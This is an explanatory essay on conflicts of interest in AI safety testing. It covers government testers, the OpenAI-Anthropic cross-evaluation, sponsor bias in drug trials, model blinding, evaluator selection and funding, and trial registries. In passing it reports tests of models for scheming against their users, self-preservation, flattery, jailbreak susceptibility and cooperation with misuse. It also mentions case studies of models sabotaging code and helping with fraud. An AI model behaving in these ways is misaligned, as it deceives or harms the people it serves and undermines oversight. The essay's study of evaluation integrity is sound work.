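Government testers can also have conflicts of interest, because governments are customers of the companies whose models they test. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the US testing center has agreements with all four. Governments may also want a foreign model to look bad. When the center reported security risks in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, the commerce secretary, whose department runs the center, used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may be right, but the center had a motive to look hard for security risks.

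### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

The closest precedent for developers checking each other's work is an exercise that OpenAI and Anthropic published in August 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, made things up, or schemed against the people they worked for. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for behaviors including flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing and cooperation with misuse.

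OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, but left the models' trained refusals in place. OpenAI used Claude through the public API, as a paying customer would.

The results were mixed for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude did slightly better than o3 at following the developer's instructions but worse at resisting jailbreaks. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. VentureBeat reported that the companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than reasoning models.

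Two details suggest that OpenAI tried to be fair. In one test, it replayed conversations its staff had designed to defeat OpenAI's own models, and it acknowledged that Claude could therefore be expected to do well. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes, which a hostile tester could have ignored.

But the stakes were low, because both companies had released newer models by the time they published. OpenAI's introduction even mentioned the improvements in GPT-5. One friendly round of testing cannot show whether the companies would be as fair about a result that threatened a launch.

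The exercise was also very different from an uplift trial. It had no human participants or control group, and OpenAI said it was exploring what models tend to do rather than estimating real-world harm. An uplift trial would give dozens of volunteers weeks of access to a rival's model with its safeguards off, and the tester would keep the transcripts. At Active Site, 77 people sending 23 prompts a day over about 37 sessions would have received about 65,000 answers. A competitor could train its own model on such answers, a practice called distillation.

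The two companies already had reason to distrust each other. In the month they published the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to a second round of testing in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says the contract would have been legally binding, covered only models already on sale, and required each company to promise not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies reached the contract stage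 but abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan, who writes for investors, points to liability as a deterrent, because a company that releases a model after a rival's written warning has created evidence against itself.

Those terms would have been a poor fit for an uplift trial. The ban on keeping data would protect against distillation, but it would also destroy the transcripts needed for reanalysis. A third party could hold the transcripts instead.

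Developers can study rivals' released models without the rivals' cooperation. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July 2026 article with four case studies of misbehaviour by models from several developers, including sabotaged code and help with fraud. But a trial of a closed model with its safeguards off requires the owner's cooperation, so a company that fears the result can decline.

If two developers did agree to run uplift trials, they could check for favouritism by having each team test both models with the same protocol. Suppose developers A and B get these risk ratios:

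| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| A's team | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| B's team | 1.9 | 1.3 |

A's team finds that B's model gives 1.5 times as much uplift as A's, and B's team finds that A's model gives nearly 1.5 times as much as B's. The models are almost equal when the two results are averaged on a logarithmic scale, but each team's ratio for the rival's model is about 1.48 times the ratio for its own. If all four ratios came from separate trials with the same sampling error as the bicycle example, the 95 percent interval for that 1.48 would run from about 0.8 to 2.8, so the difference could still be due to chance. The design would also fail to detect an unspoken agreement to test both models leniently.

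### What drug trials show about sponsors

Medicine has far more evidence on how sponsors affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies favour a product, a ratio of 1.27 means about 64 percent of sponsored ones do.

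The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality, such as randomization and follow-up, and were better at blinding. A reviewer using a standard checklist would therefore miss much of the problem. The bias may come from the choice of comparison or from leaving unwelcome results unpublished. Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies.

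Trials of one company's drug against another's are the nearest equivalent to testing a rival's model. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotics and found that 90 percent of the company-sponsored ones favoured the sponsor's drug. They titled the paper *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. A sponsor can get this result by giving the competing drug at a poor dose. Similarly, a developer running an uplift trial could favour its own model by giving participants training, prompts and tools that suit the rival's model poorly.

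Drug trials are an imperfect analogy. A drug company usually needs a big, careful trial to find the large effect it wants, whereas a small, sloppy trial can easily produce the null result that an AI developer may prefer. Drug regulators can also demand the full data before approving a product, but no regulator has equivalent power over uplift trials. Companies may also sponsor drugs that are more likely to work, in which case some of the 1.27 is not bias.

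Too few uplift trials have published results to show whether a similar bias exists. There are only about ten, and detecting a rise from 50 to 64 percent with 80 percent power would take about 210 sponsored trials and 210 independent ones. Anthropic reported more uplift from its own model than RAND had found with earlier chatbots, which doesn't fit a simple story of developers hiding danger.

### How two existing trials handled interests

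Two funders of the Active Site trial, the Frontier Model Forum and the biosecurity grant-maker Sentinel Bio, had seats on the advisory board that authorized publication. According to Hong and colleagues, funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

The two funders may well have wanted different results, since one represents AI developers and the other exists to reduce biological risks. That offers some protection, but a person whose employer belongs to the industry being tested should not help decide whether to make the result public. Funders could advise on hazards but take no part in that decision.

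The trial was better protected against bias once it was under way. A committee of three people who didn't know which participants had AI decided who had attended enough to be included in a secondary analysis. This mattered because the AI group's lead in cell culture was statistically significant only in that analysis. But blinding doesn't prevent bias in the choice of task or make up for a task that hardly anyone can finish.

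In Amazon's study, the developer and its contractor were much closer. Of the paper's eleven authors, five worked at Amazon, two had done the work while employed there, and four were from Nemesys Insights. The authors included the experts who helped write the danger criteria. Gupta and colleagues disclose these affiliations, and their finding of radiological uplift was inconvenient for Amazon. Still, the same people had an interest in the model, the criteria and the success of the framework. A second team should at least choose its own criteria before reading the paper's.

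### Hiding the model

A trial of several rivals' models could hide the models' names from participants, as Amazon's trial did, by using the same plain chat window for every model and instructing each one not to reveal its developer.

Even if the models are disguised, testers may be able to tell which is which. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a program to identify which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance, and it still did well after another model had rewritten or translated the text. People are probably worse at this than a trained program, but a developer's staff may have read thousands of their own model's answers and might recognize its style.

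Organizers can test the disguise by asking participants to guess the model. With three models and 60 people, about 20 would guess correctly by chance, and 28 or more correct answers would suggest that the disguise had failed. Rewriting the models' answers to remove their style would be a poor solution because it could correct or introduce technical errors.

Even if a model has a recognizable writing style, a wet-lab trial can hide its identity from the people who matter most to the result. The staff who measure cells see only coded samples, which don't reveal that style. The analysts can work with groups labeled A, B and C and settle every exclusion before anyone reveals which group is which. In a planning trial, this blinds the analysts but not the graders, who have to read text that a model may have helped to write.

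### Choosing teams and graders

A developer that picks the teams that check its work can pick lenient ones. Suppose six teams are qualified to replicate a trial and two of them are lenient. The developer could hire those two, but a random draw of two teams would select both with a probability of 1 in 15.

Random assignment works less well if the evaluators in the pool share the same bias. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, share staff and funders with one another, the industry, and charities linked to effective altruism. He cites the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight, who was a policy adviser at OpenAI, ran a charity's AI programme and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Such experience also makes someone a competent evaluator, and a shared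 background does not prove that anyone distorts a result. But random assignment would be more convincing if the pool included university laboratories and foreign institutes.

Developers' security rules could further shrink the pool of outside evaluators. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that one idea under discussion is to ban embedded reviewers from working at two AI companies at once. The ban would make leaks to rivals less likely, but if it applied to whole evaluation firms and not just individual reviewers, no firm with embedded reviewers could run the same trial on two companies' models at the same time.

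Random assignment stops a developer from choosing who tests its model, even if everyone recognizes the model, but the assigned team may still favour a company it hopes to work for next year. A rule against the team taking that company's money for, say, two years after the trial would help, though small laboratories would want compensation.

Independent graders are a better solution when a model's style is recognizable, because a grader with no stake in any developer has no reason to let it affect the score. Their independence matters most when the trial uses an absolute threshold, such as Anthropic's limit of 1.8 critical failures. A panel that grades everyone too generously can move a model across that threshold, but it has less effect on a comparison between people with and without AI. For biological plans, it is hard to find qualified graders with no ties to developers or their contractors.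 A trial could use two panels, one nominated by each side, and publish both averages.

### Pooling the money

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size can probably do without Anthropic's fees, but a small biosecurity laboratory with one large client probably depends on that client financially, even if it owns no shares in it.

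Stanciuc reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government money would be better than paying evaluators directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. It criticizes the current arrangement, in which companies either test their own systems or choose the vendors who test them.

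Air pollution research offers a precedent. In the 1990s, US industry groups disputed two studies that linked fine particles to early deaths and whose participants had been promised confidentiality. The Health Effects Institute, which car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency fund jointly, chose an outside team by competition and arranged access to the records. In 2000, Daniel Krewski and colleagues reported that they had audited the data, reproduced the main results and found influences, such as education, that the original teams had not fully explored. The agency wanted the studies upheld and much of industry did not, but because the institute had funding from both sides, neither could easily dismiss the reanalysis as the other's work.

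A fund that only developers paid into would lack that balance, because every donor benefits if trials generally find little risk. Government money would help if the government does not also hope to buy the model. Donors should commit several years' money in advance and have no say over which teams, tasks or models the fund chooses. Otherwise a donor could punish an unwelcome result by withdrawing. With such a fund, it does little harm if a team recognizes the model it is testing, because the team's next grant does not depend on that model's owner.

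### Publishing every trial

Antidepressant trials show how journals can give a misleading picture when companies can choose which results to publish. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US drug regulator's assessments of 74 registered trials with the versions in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished and 11 had been published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulator considered only 51 percent of all 74 positive.

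Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials because the regulator had a complete list. For uplift trials, the registry would have to provide that list, and each summary would need to state who paid for the trial, who chose the team, and the results for each group. This remedy works just as well when everyone knows whose model was tested.

Stan cites Reuters as reporting that both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what embedded reviewers could publish until at least 5 October 2026. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that reviewers could say when the cuts were large. A new replication team would need Anthropic's review and approval when its independence mattered most.

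The duty to publish should begin when the first participant starts work. If it covered only completed trials, a developer that disliked the early results could stop the trial and publish nothing.
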